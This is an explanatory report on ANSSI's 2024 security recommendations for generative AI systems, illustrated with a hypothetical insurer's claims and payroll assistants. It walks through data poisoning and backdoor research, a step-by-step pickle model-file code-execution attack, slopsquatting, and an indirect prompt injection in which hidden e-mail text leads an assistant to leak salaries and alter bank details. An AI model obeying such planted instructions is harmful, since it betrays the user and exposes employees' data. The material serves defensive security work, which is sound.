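# ANSSI's 2024 security recommendations for generative AI systems

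## What the guide is and which attacks it is meant to stop

*Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information), gives 35 recommendations to organisations that build, host or use generative AI. Generative AI models learn from examples to produce text, images or other content. The guide concerns systems based on large language models (LLMs), which write text close to ordinary human language. It covers only the security of AI systems, which ANSSI's overview *Artificial intelligence (AI)* distinguishes from the use of AI in defence and by attackers.

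The French original dates from 29 April 2024, and ANSSI published an English translation on 27 September 2024. The guide is intended for developers, administrators, security managers, IT managers and users in public bodies and companies.

ANSSI's recommendations have no normative force unless a regulation provides otherwise, according to a notice at the front of the French original, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024). The notice adds that they are suited to the threats at the time of publication. The English version omits the sentence about normative force, though it also offers the advice "as is". It is a courtesy translation, and the French text prevails where the two conflict. Some differences affect the meaning. For example, R13, on secure Internet gateways, applies to AI systems "hosted on the Internet" in the English version, but to systems *exposés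 sur Internet* (exposed to the Internet) in the French. The French wording clearly covers a public chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but it is doubtful whether the English does.

An organisation can make the guide's advice binding in its own security policy. Clusif's *Modèle de PSSI IA* (2025), a model security policy from a French association of information-security professionals, reuses the guide's phases and attack classes and turns some of its advice into internal rules. For example, it forbids letting generative AI write code for cryptography or access-rights modules, which ANSSI strongly recommends against.

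### Scope and premise

ANSSI had four uses in mind: summarising documents, finding information in a collection of documents or writing text from it, running chatbots, and generating source code. The guide is mainly about systems that output text, though their input may include images, sound or video. ANSSI says most of the recommendations also suit image and video generators, which the guide does not treat separately.

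The guide does not cover data quality or model performance, which ANSSI regards as business criteria, or ethics, privacy, intellectual property and personal data, which are outside the agency's expertise. The reasoning is clearer in ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, a short definition of the field under which cybersecurity presupposes an attacker. If a model invents a fact without being attacked, ANSSI treats this as a reliability problem, which belongs to safety.

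ANSSI admits that security cannot be cleanly separated from the quality of a model's answers. One of its examples is a system that writes firewall rules from requests in plain language. If the model mistakenly makes the rules too lax, an attacker can get in later. Some of the guide's own recommendations also concern answer quality. R24 calls for testing it, and R9, which advises against automatic critical actions, is based partly on the fact that LLMs are unpredictable and sometimes make things up. ANSSI later addressed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves through other software, in *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a brief text of 30 October 2026.

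The guide's main premise is that a generative AI system is first of all an ordinary business application, so it needs the same security baseline as any other, plus protection against threats specific to AI. The French data protection authority, CNIL, holds much the same view. In *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development*, CNIL says the most likely risks are in components such as backups, interfaces and communications, and that an attacker may reach training data more easily through a software flaw than through a sophisticated attack on the model. On this view, securing backups comes before buying a product to screen prompts.

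### Phases, components and responsibilities

To illustrate the guide's terms, suppose an insurer wants an assistant for its claims staff. It fine-tunes an LLM (trains it further) on old claims letters. The assistant can search the current policy documents, look up repair prices on outside websites and draft e-mails to customers.

ANSSI divides the life of such a system into training, deployment and production. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from a French cybersecurity hub and an association of AI organisations, describes who is involved in each phase. In training, data scientists work in a development environment. In deployment, they and the IT administrators integrate the system through an automated chain of builds and tests. In production, the end users, here the claims staff, start using it. Re-training starts the cycle again,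 but usually repeats only the last steps, such as fine-tuning. The phases can also take place in different locations, so the insurer could train in a public cloud and run everything else in-house.

Campus Cyber and Hub France IA found ANSSI's life cycle too coarse for classifying attacks and chose a seven-stage one from the OECD instead. They also point out that ANSSI's version has no phase for decommissioning, when an organisation has to delete data securely and shut the system down. This is a minor gap, since the guide offers its life cycle only as an illustration.

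The question a claims handler types is called a query, or prompt. An input filter checks it for malicious or illegitimate requests. The system then searches a vector database, which indexes the policy documents in numerical form so that software can find related passages, and adds what it finds to the question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). ANSSI has since published a separate guide to it, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, and warns there that attackers already use some of the published attacks on RAG components.

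The enriched question goes to the AI model, which the guide defines narrowly as a neural network and its parameters. The parameters are the weights, which set the strength of the connections between neurons, and constants called biases. An output filter inspects the model's answer before the handler sees it. Plugins connect the system to other resources, in this case the mail server and the price websites. The AI system is all of these parts together with the user interface, the databases and the logs. ANSSI stresses that the order of the steps can vary and that not every system has every part. Its diagram is meant to help find the paths an attacker might take, so it includes the people with access: developers, administrators and auditors as well as users.

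The insurer need not do all of this itself, and the security measures depend on how it divides the work. If a contractor trains the model, the insurer has to make sure that the contractor encrypts the data, isolates it from other customers, protects the keys and erases everything securely before reassigning the machines. If the insurer uses a ready-made model, an untrustworthy supplier may have trained it to react unexpectedly to one particular query, which is a form of supply-chain attack. ANSSI suggests auditing such a model or keeping it out of critical applications. In its definition of AI cybersecurity, ANSSI treats training as part of the supply chain of any system in production, so anyone who corrupts the training data also corrupts the running system. If the insurer subscribes to a finished service, it controls almost nothing inside the system, but it can still control what its staff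 send to the service and which of its own files and applications the service may reach.

### Three classes of attack and six scenarios

ANSSI took its classes of attack from CNIL's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022), which sorts attacks by their timing and their aim.

- **Manipulation.** The attacker sends malicious queries to a system in production and so diverts its behaviour. The result can be an unexpected answer, a dangerous action or a denial of service, in which legitimate users can no longer use the system.
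- **Infection.** The attacker contaminates the system during training, by altering the training data (poisoning) or by inserting a backdoor, a hidden way to control it later.
- **Exfiltration.** The attacker steals information from a system in production: training data, users' data or the model's parameters. One technique, membership inference, consists of working out whether a given record was in the training data.

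CNIL wrote this in April 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Its examples of evasion, the best-known form of manipulation, come mainly from computer vision, where a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely wrong answer. The classes carry over to LLMs fairly well, but indirect prompt injection is harder to place. In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or a web page that the model will read. ANSSI defines manipulation by malicious queries, but here the attacker sends no query. The agency discusses the problem in connection with R26 and R27 but does not give it a separate place in the classification.

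ANSSI sets four security needs to counter these attacks. For the insurer, confidentiality means claims files, staff queries and model parameters do not leak. Integrity means nobody can change how the assistant behaves, whether through the model, the training data or the scripts and libraries around it. Availability means the assistant keeps working under hostile use. Traceability means the insurer can explain what the system did and establish who did what, which it will want to know after an incident. The agency's general definition of AI cybersecurity includes only the first three, which are the traditional goals of cybersecurity.

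ANSSI then describes six attack scenarios, three of which begin before the system goes live. Suppose the insurer adds a partner's claims letters to its training data. An attacker with access to that source can plant letters that cause the model to recommend payment whenever a certain phrase appears, and nobody notices until someone uses the phrase (scenario 1). An attacker inside the development environment can directly alter the model's parameters or the configuration of a component such as the output filter (scenario 2). If the insurer relies on an outside service to test each version before release, an attacker who gains access to that service can send a false result back into the integration chain so that a compromised version passes (scenario 3).

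Once the assistant is running, an attacker can ask it questions that extract training data or other people's queries, or overload it with malicious requests (scenario 4). An attacker with access to one of the price websites can return a link to a malicious page, and the model then includes that link in its answer to the claims handler (scenario 5). An attacker who takes over the mail plugin can insert malicious code into the body of an e-mail that the assistant has drafted (scenario 6), which the customer sees as a message from the insurer.

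Most of these scenarios start with an attacker gaining access to a data store, a development environment, a test service or a plugin. Ordinary security should prevent this, which fits the guide's premise. But a user can type a malicious query into the text box, and the owner of a website can serve a harmful page, without breaking into anything. So Campus Cyber and Hub France IA overstate the case when they write that any attack on an AI system goes through a classical entry path. Some scenarios are also better supported by real incidents than others. In CERT-FR's threat summary *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (4 February 2026), ANSSI reported that it did not yet know of any incident involving tampering with a generative model's training data, though it considered the risk real.

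The harms ANSSI lists are damage to the reputation of public services, leaks of sensitive data, theft of model weights, the spread of an attack to connected applications such as internal mail, and sabotage through vulnerabilities in AI-generated code. Every organisation faces the risk of a data leak, whatever it uses the system for. Theft of the weights is a loss in itself and can also help the thief improve other attacks.

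### R1, R2 and the other recommendations

The first two recommendations put the premise and the threat model into practice. R1 is to integrate security into all three phases. The measures depend on who is responsible for what, and they must cover the system's links with other applications inside and outside the organisation. For the baseline, ANSSI refers readers to its general hygiene guide, which is not specific to AI. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) makes R1 more concrete by recommending that organisations add a process for AI to their existing procedure for building security into projects, and that they assess proofs of concept properly before putting them into production. This assessment is sensible because a useful experiment can easily become a service without anyone deciding that it should.

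R2 is to carry out a risk analysis before training. ANSSI names five things to cover, and the insurer could go through them as follows:

- map everything connected with the model, from software libraries and the partner's letters to the price websites and the mail server;
- identify which parts of the system will process the insurer's own data, including whatever staff type into their queries;
- settle who is responsible for each phase and what goes to subcontractors;
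- work out the direct and indirect effects of a wrong or malicious answer, such as an unjustified payment or a harmful link in a customer's inbox;
- consider how to protect the training data.

The timing matters because training fixes some choices. Once the insurer has trained the model on the claims letters, for instance, it cannot give one employee access to them through the model and refuse it to another. An organisation that buys a finished model cannot follow R2 literally, because someone else has already trained the model. The natural time for it to apply R2 is before it chooses a model.

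ANSSI gives EBIOS-RM, its own method for assessing and treating cyber risks, as an example but does not require it. Campus Cyber recommends EBIOS-RM or an equivalent, with an added questionnaire on AI and attention to legal, reputational and operational effects. Clusif also demands a risk analysis for every AI system but bases it on the AI risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Clusif takes its list of threats from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The insurer could use either approach and satisfy R2, as long as it covers the five points.

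The remaining recommendations follow the life cycle and then cover special cases. The count below comes from Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, which place R1 and R2 among the general recommendations. In the guide, both appear before the general recommendations, in the chapters on the life cycle and on attacks.

| Group | Recommendations | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | R1–R17 | 17 | risk analysis, trusted libraries, hosting, limits on automatic actions |
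| Training | R18–R21 | 4 | choice and integrity of training data |
| Deployment | R22–R24 | 3 | security audits and business tests before launch |
| Production | R25–R29 | 5 | filters, links to other applications, logs |
| AI-generated source code | R30–R32 | 3 | checks on code, awareness among developers |
| AI services for the public | R33 | 1 | stronger protection for exposed services |
| Third-party AI tools | R34–R35 | 2 | no sensitive data in public tools, reviews of access rights |

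Nearly half of the recommendations are general, and many of those could appear in a guide to any business software, such as the ones on secure development, administrators' accounts, separate environments and a fallback for when the system fails. The two recommendations on third-party tools are for organisations that only subscribe to someone else's AI system and run none of their own.

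## Protecting components, training data and generated code

The insurer writes only a small part of its claims assistant. The base model, software libraries, partner's letters and repair prices all come from outside, and a flaw or malicious content in any of them can end up in the system. ANSSI recommends mapping all the libraries and external modules in the project and assessing how far the organisation can trust each one (R3), and doing the same for data sources that the organisation does not manage (R4). It wants the work on libraries to begin in the design phase, when they are still easy to replace.

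R4 applies to training data, to the datasets an organisation uses to measure the model's performance, and to the data the system looks up in production. ANSSI offers no scale for rating trust, but for datasets it refers readers to criteria from CNIL and to *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal for documenting where a dataset comes from. The insurer might ask who at the partner company can edit the letters and how many of them were written by strangers, since anyone can file a claim, including a fraudster.

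A map of this kind soon goes out of date unless someone maintains it. One tool for maintaining it is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. ANSSI and BSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), a joint report with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, recommends SBOMs so that an organisation can quickly check whether it uses a library found to be vulnerable. For an AI system, the list should also include models and datasets, because a poisoned dataset will not show up in a list of libraries. ANSSI lists a text on SBOMs among its joint international publications on AI, next to a declaration of the G7 cybersecurity working group of 27 May 2026.

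R5 recommends applying DevSecOps in all phases, which means building security into development and operations. Developers should have only the access they need to the automated build chain. They should store passwords and keys securely, sign their code, and test it both by analysing the source and running it. Any software project needs these measures. ANSSI's advice on secure programming languages explicitly includes fine-tuning scripts, which can easily start as a data scientist's experiment and miss the usual review.

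### Model files that can run code

Recommendation R6 covers the files that store a trained model. The model's parameters are arrays of numbers, but some file formats can also contain executable code. ANSSI says organisations should forbid insecure formats such as pickle, and it recommends formats such as safetensors.

Pickle is the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects, and many machine-learning tools have used it for model files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. These instructions have a legitimate use, since some objects cannot be rebuilt without calling a function. An attacker can exploit them as follows:

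1. The attacker writes a Python class with a special method, `__reduce__`, which specifies how to rebuild an object of that class. The method names `os.system`, a function that runs operating-system commands, and supplies a command that downloads malware.
2. The attacker saves an object of this class in a model file, next to genuine weights, and publishes the file.
3. A data scientist at the insurer downloads the file and loads it in the usual way.
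4. Python follows the instructions, fetches `os.system` and calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs with the data scientist's access rights.
5. Python loads the rest of the file, and the model works normally.

The attack happens before anyone types a prompt, and the model's answers may be good, so testing them would not reveal it. In its threat summary of February 2026, CERT-FR warned that open models for generating code can be malicious or compromised and can install a backdoor on a user's machine as soon as the user downloads them. With pickle, the code runs when the file is loaded rather than downloaded, but many tools do both in one step.

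The safetensors format keeps parameters strictly separate from executable code, as ANSSI wants. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file contains the numbers in those arrays. The loading software reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker cannot insert a command that the software would carry out.

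Safetensors only prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded. Converting a model to safetensors does not remove a backdoor in its weights. Some models also come with their own Python files, and a user who lets these run loses the protection, so the insurer has to assess them under R3. Converting an old pickle file usually means loading it once, which is best done on an isolated machine.

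### What an integrity check can show

R19 is to protect the integrity of training data throughout the training cycle, for example by systematically checking the signature or hash of the files. A hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, and modern hash functions make it practically impossible to create a different file with the same hash. R20 extends this protection to the trained model and to the scripts and programs around it, with regular checks.

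Suppose an attacker carries out ANSSI's first scenario on 20 February by adding 300 poisoned letters to the partner's files. On 1 March, the partner sends the insurer an archive of 40,000 letters that includes them. The insurer hashes the archive that day and stores the result. On 15 March, just before training, it computes the hash again. The two values match, so training goes ahead with the poisoned letters included.

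The check correctly showed that nobody had changed the archive between 1 and 15 March, and it would have detected the letters if the attacker had added them on 10 March. But a hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. A signature from the partner would not have helped either, because the poisoned archive did come from the partner.

If the partner had recorded a hash for each letter on the day it was filed, 300 letters without a record would have stood out, but a fraudster's own letter, filed in the normal way, would still pass. R4 is therefore the more important measure against poisoning at the source, since the insurer has to judge the source before it computes the first hash. If the partner later reports a break-in, the hashes also help the insurer work out which deliveries are suspect and which models it trained on them.

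### How much poison it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations tested the kind of assumption that makes 300 letters out of 40,000 seem too few to matter. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

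The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, while 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is all the insurer does. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The insurer therefore cannot count on its own letters to dilute any poisoned ones from the partner.

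Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and do not know whether more complex ones, such as a harmful action by an agent, need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Planting a backdoor may therefore be easy, but it is still unclear how often one would survive in a finished product.

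In its summary of 4 February 2026, CERT-FR cited the 250-document result and said ANSSI knew of no such incident. The lack of known incidents is only weak reassurance, because a backdoor can go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger.

### Why screening the data is not enough

Research from 2026 suggests that inspecting training data and removing anything suspicious will miss some attacks. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write training data that passed a screening system and still made a small research model misbehave. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that data that is harmless in its original context can still cause unsafe behaviour after fine-tuning, so checking each example separately may not be enough.

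Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can activate poisoned data that has no effect by itself. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction for prompts with other names or none. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

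Clarke and colleagues offer the simplified hypothesis that the poisoned examples alone don't teach the model to connect German with the name in particular, because they always combine the name with the task. The clean examples supply the contrast by showing the same task without the name. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with unrelated instruction data, the effect disappeared. Apart from a small image classifier, they fine-tuned only two small language models, on poisoned data they had made themselves.

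The insurer's clean data would be its own claims letters, which are very similar to the partner's. It could train a trial model on the partner's letters, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by combining the two sets. It should therefore test the separate deliveries and also the model it trains on the final mixture. It could also remove features that reveal where a letter came from, such as the partner's letterhead. Clarke and colleagues suggest this kind of standardisation but have not tested it.

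### Retraining and tests before launch

In R21, ANSSI advises against retraining a model directly in production. This includes online learning, in which a model learns continuously from what users send it. ANSSI prefers training on data that someone has selected and tested. If the claims assistant learned from every exchange, a dishonest employee could corrupt its behavior through ordinary prompts. Instead, the insurer can retrain at fixed intervals, when performance falls below a threshold, or on demand, always in the separate training environment. The system then adapts more slowly, but the delay is much smaller for an assistant that uses RAG, because the insurer can update a policy document without retraining the model.

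Nobody should be able to tamper with the new version on its way to production. ANSSI recommends deploying it from a separate administration system (R22) and having administrators use dedicated, well-protected workstations. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the finished model without touching the training data.

R23 recommends security tests before launch, including penetration tests of the web servers and databases, tests of the system's own code, automated attacks on the model, and more sophisticated manual attacks by auditors. ANSSI suggests using firms with PASSI, its qualification for security auditors, and also wants the teams to have training in AI. The PASSI requirements it cites date from October 2015, so the insurer should ask a qualified firm about its experience with language models.

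R24 adds tests of answer quality, which ANSSI suggests repeating regularly after launch. These tests can reveal that a model has become generally worse. A backdoor is much harder to find because the testers do not know the trigger and the model behaves normally on every other query, so data must still be chosen carefully even when the tests are good.

### Code written by AI

AI-generated source code also comes from outside the organization. ANSSI warns that the code may contain vulnerabilities and that an attacker who has compromised the model may use it to insert backdoors. ANSSI and BSI cite a 2022 study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University, who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs they generated with a coding assistant. One cause is old code in the training data, from which models learn outdated practices such as weak methods of protecting passwords.

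Coding assistants also sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Attackers collect these invented names and register malicious packages under them, so a developer who follows the assistant's suggestion installs the attacker's software. CERT-FR reports that attackers already use this technique, called slopsquatting. ANSSI and BSI cite an experiment by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues (2024), who had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and found that 19.7% of the imported packages were invented. The rate varied greatly between models and programming languages, and it describes the models of that time.

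R30 is to check AI-generated code systematically, including the libraries it refers to. More specifically, ANSSI and BSI say developers should look at an unknown package's creation date, number of users and project activity. They also suggest a list of permitted packages, which is probably the better defence because it does not depend on a developer noticing a suspicious package.

R30 also forbids running AI-generated code automatically in the development environment or saving it automatically to the code repository. This is awkward for today's coding agents, which run the code they write and use the error messages to correct it. A sensible compromise is to let an agent work in an isolated environment with no access to real passwords or data, and to require human approval before its code enters the repository. ANSSI and BSI already recommend isolating the development environment to limit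 the damage from malicious libraries.

ANSSI and BSI also say that developers should generally check and "reproduce" generated code. They presumably mean "reviewed and understood", the phrase they use elsewhere in the report, since rewriting all the code would make the tool pointless. Reviewing still takes time, so if developers produce more code with AI, the agencies want security and quality teams to grow accordingly or become equally more productive. R32 supports this with awareness campaigns for developers and, optionally, training in writing better prompts. Campus Cyber drew on the joint advice for its implementation guide.

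R31 is the hardest of these recommendations to follow today. ANSSI strongly advises against using AI to generate blocks of code for cryptography, managing access rights or processing sensitive data. A block is a complete unit, such as a function or script, so using AI to complete a single line is still acceptable. When ANSSI (2024) published the joint advice, it expected coding assistants to become indispensable to software development. AI now writes much professional code, and people also consult it on the subjects that R31 treats as critical. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for borders and justice, describes in a 2026 report how AI can propose security strategies covering authentication, authorisation and encryption.

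R31 still makes sense for cryptography and access rights. These modules are a small part of most applications, a mistake in them can expose everything else, and developers should normally use established libraries for cryptography. The third category is much too broad for an insurer, because almost all its software processes sensitive data. For this category, the insurer would do better to follow the joint advice of October 2024, which relies on review rather than a list of forbidden modules, and to add a second reviewer for any code that handles claims files. Better models weaken the case for R31 by introducing fewer accidental vulnerabilities, but a compromised model could still insert a backdoor.

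## Controlling who sees the data, where the system runs and what it may do

ANSSI bases its confidentiality advice on the premise that an AI model is as sensitive as the data used to train and retrain it. Models sometimes regurgitate, or give answers close to passages in their training data, and attackers can try to provoke this. ANSSI therefore advises organisations to assume that anyone with access to a trained model could obtain the data it was trained on.

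A database can prevent such leaks because it stores each record separately and can check a user's rights before returning one. Training a neural network instead adjusts many shared parameters slightly for each example, and the finished model uses the same parameters to answer everyone, so an administrator has no separate records to attach permissions to. The insurer can instruct the model to withhold certain facts, but a user may find a wording that gets around the instruction.

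Three recommendations follow from this. R7 is to map the data in every phase at the design stage, including users' queries and the model's answers. R8 is to decide early which data to use for training and which data the system should only look up. Access rights can be applied only to the data it looks up. R18 is to train a model only on data that its users may legitimately see.

### Payroll records: training or retrieval

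Suppose the insurer wants a second assistant to answer questions from all 2,000 employees about pay and leave. Anna, a claims handler, may see only her own payroll records, while Claire, who works in human resources, may see everyone's.

If the insurer fine-tunes a model on the records, Anna can ask what her manager earns and may get the right answer. The model might invent a figure instead, but the insurer can't rely on that to keep the salary private. Under R18, only people with Claire's rights could use this model, which defeats its purpose. The model would also be out of date after the next pay rise.

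With retrieval, the records stay in the payroll database:

1. Anna logs in and asks how much holiday pay she received in July.
2. The assistant sends a search to the database, together with proof of Anna's identity.
3. The database checks her rights and returns only her own records.
4. The assistant adds them to her question and sends both to the model, which writes the answer.

If Anna asks about her manager's salary, the search returns nothing and the model can at most guess. The system checks her access rights before the model receives any data, so a clever prompt makes no difference. If Claire moves to another department, the insurer can change her rights the same day without retraining the model.

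This only works if the insurer sets it up carefully. ANSSI points out that access rights for retrieved data depend on what the storage tools offer. A vector database often contains copies of the original text. If the insurer copies the payroll records into one without their access rights, Anna's search will find everyone's pay. The same happens if the assistant always searches with a single account that can read everything. *Securing RAG* (2025), a review of weak points from data preparation to the model, warns that RAG brings new security and privacy problems, particularly with sensitive data. The RAG guide that ANSSI published on 17 November 2026 covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these systems, and how they access, select and use outside sources.

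Retraining can undo the separation. Claire's conversations with the assistant will contain other people's salaries, and if the insurer later trains the model on all conversations, those salaries end up in the parameters. ANSSI therefore wants organisations to reconsider access rights each time they retrain.

Anonymised or synthetic data sometimes solves the problem, but ANSSI warns that attackers may be able to recover the original information, for instance by comparing it with other datasets. In a payroll file, the job title "chief actuary" identifies one person even without a name. Campus Cyber suggests training one small model on sensitive data and another on public data, then choosing between them according to the user. This could suit an organisation with two clear groups of users, but the insurer would need about 2,000 models for payroll because almost every employee has different rights.

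### Administrators, hosting and isolation

An administrator can bypass these controls by changing a dataset, connecting a new application or ordering a retraining. In R10, ANSSI recommends requiring approval for such operations and having administrators carry them out from dedicated accounts and workstations, with as few rights as possible and temporary access tokens. ANSSI also wants the development environment to be as secure as production. Otherwise, if a developer tests the pay assistant with real records, attackers can get at those records more easily there than in the finished system.

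Hosting should match the sensitivity of the data in each phase (R11), so a model fine-tuned on payroll records needs the same protection as the records. ANSSI recommends separating the training, deployment and production environments, each with its own network, servers, storage and accounts, so that an attacker who enters one cannot easily reach the next (R12). For the same reason, it recommends separating the running AI system from other business applications (R28). The separation should extend to GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for AI, because they may process sensitive data (R16). Models with the same sensitivity and security requirements can share GPUs.

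In R14, ANSSI recommends that organisations using a public cloud choose a provider with the agency's SecNumCloud security qualification if the data is sensitive, the system is critical to the business, or they do not trust the users. The pay assistant handles sensitive data, and a chatbot open to anyone would have untrusted users.

SecNumCloud sets both technical requirements, such as encryption and isolation between customers, and legal ones. The provider must have its registered office in the European Union, store and process customers' data there, and limit non-European ownership. These legal requirements are meant to keep the data out of reach of foreign law. The qualification covers the cloud service, not what a customer builds on it. If the insurer gives its assistant an account that can read every payslip, Anna can still see her manager's pay through the assistant, even when it runs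 on a SecNumCloud service.

Four other recommendations deal with exposure and failure:

- **R13** is to put a secure gateway between the Internet and the AI system, with firewalls on both sides and no use of the organisation's internal user directory for logins.
- **R15** is to keep a way of working without AI. Campus Cyber adds that organisations should rehearse an outage and be able to switch the model off during an incident.
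- **R17** concerns side-channel attacks, which use indirect clues such as timing or energy consumption. If a service sends an encrypted answer piece by piece, for example, the size of each piece may help an eavesdropper reconstruct the text. Campus Cyber suggests sending several pieces together or adding random length, but calls its measures for R17 complex and costly.
- **R33** asks for stronger protection of services open to the public, including logins, analysis of all queries and checks on answers. Such a service should use a model trained only on public data, which is R18 applied to users who could be anyone.

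### What large organisations managed to do

Campus Cyber's 2026 implementation guide shows how difficult the isolation measures are to apply. Its working group included people from BNP Paribas, BPCE, EDF, La Poste, Renault and Airbus's defence and space business, as well as several consultancies. All the contributors had trouble with physically separate storage and with getting access to GPUs in their organisations. They concluded that the cost of GPUs, which every environment needs, makes separate hardware for each phase impossible within a corporate group.

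This is the experience of one working group whose members volunteered their views, and the guide gives no budget figures or GPU counts. Still, if banks and an electricity company cannot afford separate hardware, a medium-sized insurer probably can't either.

The group proposed weaker alternatives for several recommendations:

| Recommendation | Full measure | Fallback from Campus Cyber |
|---|---|---|
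| R12 | Separate servers and storage for each phase | Logical separation of storage, GPU time in the cloud, differential privacy |
| R14 | SecNumCloud provider | Several clouds, chosen by the sensitivity of each use |
| R16 | Dedicated GPUs for each use | Virtual separation, or sharing between models with equal confidentiality |
| R28 | Dedicated servers | Containers, with the model in its own virtual machine |
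| R9 | Human intervention in critical processes | Validation by a high-level committee |

Some of these are close to what ANSSI already accepts. R12 allows logical separation of storage as a minimum, and R16 allows equally sensitive models to share GPUs. Others change the protection. Differential privacy adds controlled noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. It could make Anna's salary harder to extract from a trained model, but it would not stop an intruder moving from the training environment to production. Renting GPU time solves the shortage but sends the data to an outside provider, so the insurer has to consider R14.

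The fallback for R9 is the least convincing, because a committee can decide whether the assistant should be allowed to change bank details at all, but it cannot examine each change when it is made. The committee could supplement a human check but shouldn't replace one.

### Sending data to public AI services

ANSSI's recommendation R34 is to keep sensitive data out of generative AI tools on the Internet. ANSSI compares using such a tool to putting files on storage that belongs to the tool's supplier, and names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity as examples. The recommendation covers personal, contractual, legal and financial data, as well as passwords, access keys, classified information and protected research. It also applies when an organisation gives a public tool real data to produce synthetic training data.

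ANSSI wrote in 2024 that most services collected users' data and used it to improve their models. A contract can rule this out, but the insurer still has to trust the supplier to protect the data. This lack of control is ANSSI's main objection.

Employees find these tools useful, so a ban alone is unlikely to work. Clusif's *Sécurisation des usages de l'IA en organisation* (2026) lists leaks through prompts among the risks of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval. Campus Cyber recommends blocking public tools and offering a similar one internally. French companies seem to be moving in this direction. According to *69 % des salariés français utilisent l'IA*, the security vendor Netskope found that the share of active AI users had risen from 43% to 69% in a year, and that companies were moving staff from personal accounts to company-managed tools. A managed account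 gives the insurer more control over its staff, though the data may still go to the same supplier.

In R35, ANSSI recommends that organisations review the access rights of third-party tools that connect to their e-mails, documents or source code. They should do this as soon as they activate a tool, because the default settings may be too open, and then regularly, for example every month, because updates can change the settings. R35 is hard to combine with a strict reading of R34, since almost any company mailbox contains personal or contractual data. An insurer that follows both would have to connect such a tool only to carefully selected folders, or choose a service it can trust with everything in the mailbox.

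### An e-mail with a hidden instruction

The insurer now lets Claire's version of the pay assistant read the human resources mailbox, send e-mails and update employees' bank details. An attacker e-mails a job application. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, the attacker has written instructions for the assistant to send the managers' salaries to an outside address and replace the finance director's bank account number with another. The next morning, Claire asks the assistant to summarise her new e-mails, and it reads the hidden text along with the rest.

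This is indirect prompt injection. The access rights that kept Anna away from her manager's salary do not help, because the assistant is working for Claire, who is allowed to see all the records. Under R35, Campus Cyber suggests passing the user's rights on to the AI system. This limits what a curious employee can obtain, but it has the same weakness, since an outsider who manipulates the assistant can obtain everything its user can reach.

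The guide's other measures each deal with part of the attack:

| Measure | Effect on this attack | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R25: filter queries and answers | May recognise the hidden instruction or a list of salaries | The attacker rewords the instruction or disguises the figures |
| R26: control connections to other applications | Blocks the e-mail if the assistant may only write to approved addresses | An approved address may belong to someone dishonest |
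| R27: restrict automatic actions on uncontrolled input | Stops both actions, because a stranger's e-mail triggered them | Claire may approve them without looking |
| R9: no automatic critical actions | Stops the change of bank details, whatever triggered it | Claire may approve it without looking |
| R29: log all processing | Lets investigators reconstruct the attack | The salaries may already be gone |

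In R25, ANSSI recommends filtering users' malicious queries. Read literally, this does not cover Claire's case, because her query is harmless and the attack is in the e-mail. The insurer should therefore also filter what the assistant retrieves. In R25, ANSSI also recommends limiting the length of answers and leaving out prediction scores, which could help an attacker extract information about the model.

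R26 is more dependable because the mail server enforces it regardless of what the model outputs. ANSSI recommends documenting and approving every connection, encrypting and authenticating the traffic, and checking whether the system may use each resource. But an assistant that answers job applicants has to write to strangers, so the insurer cannot always use a list of approved addresses.

In R29, ANSSI asks organisations to log the user's query separately from what the system sent to the model. In this case, the user's query would be an innocent request for a summary, and the attacker's text would appear only in the log of what was sent to the model. The logs would also contain salaries, so they need protection and a limited retention period under data protection law.

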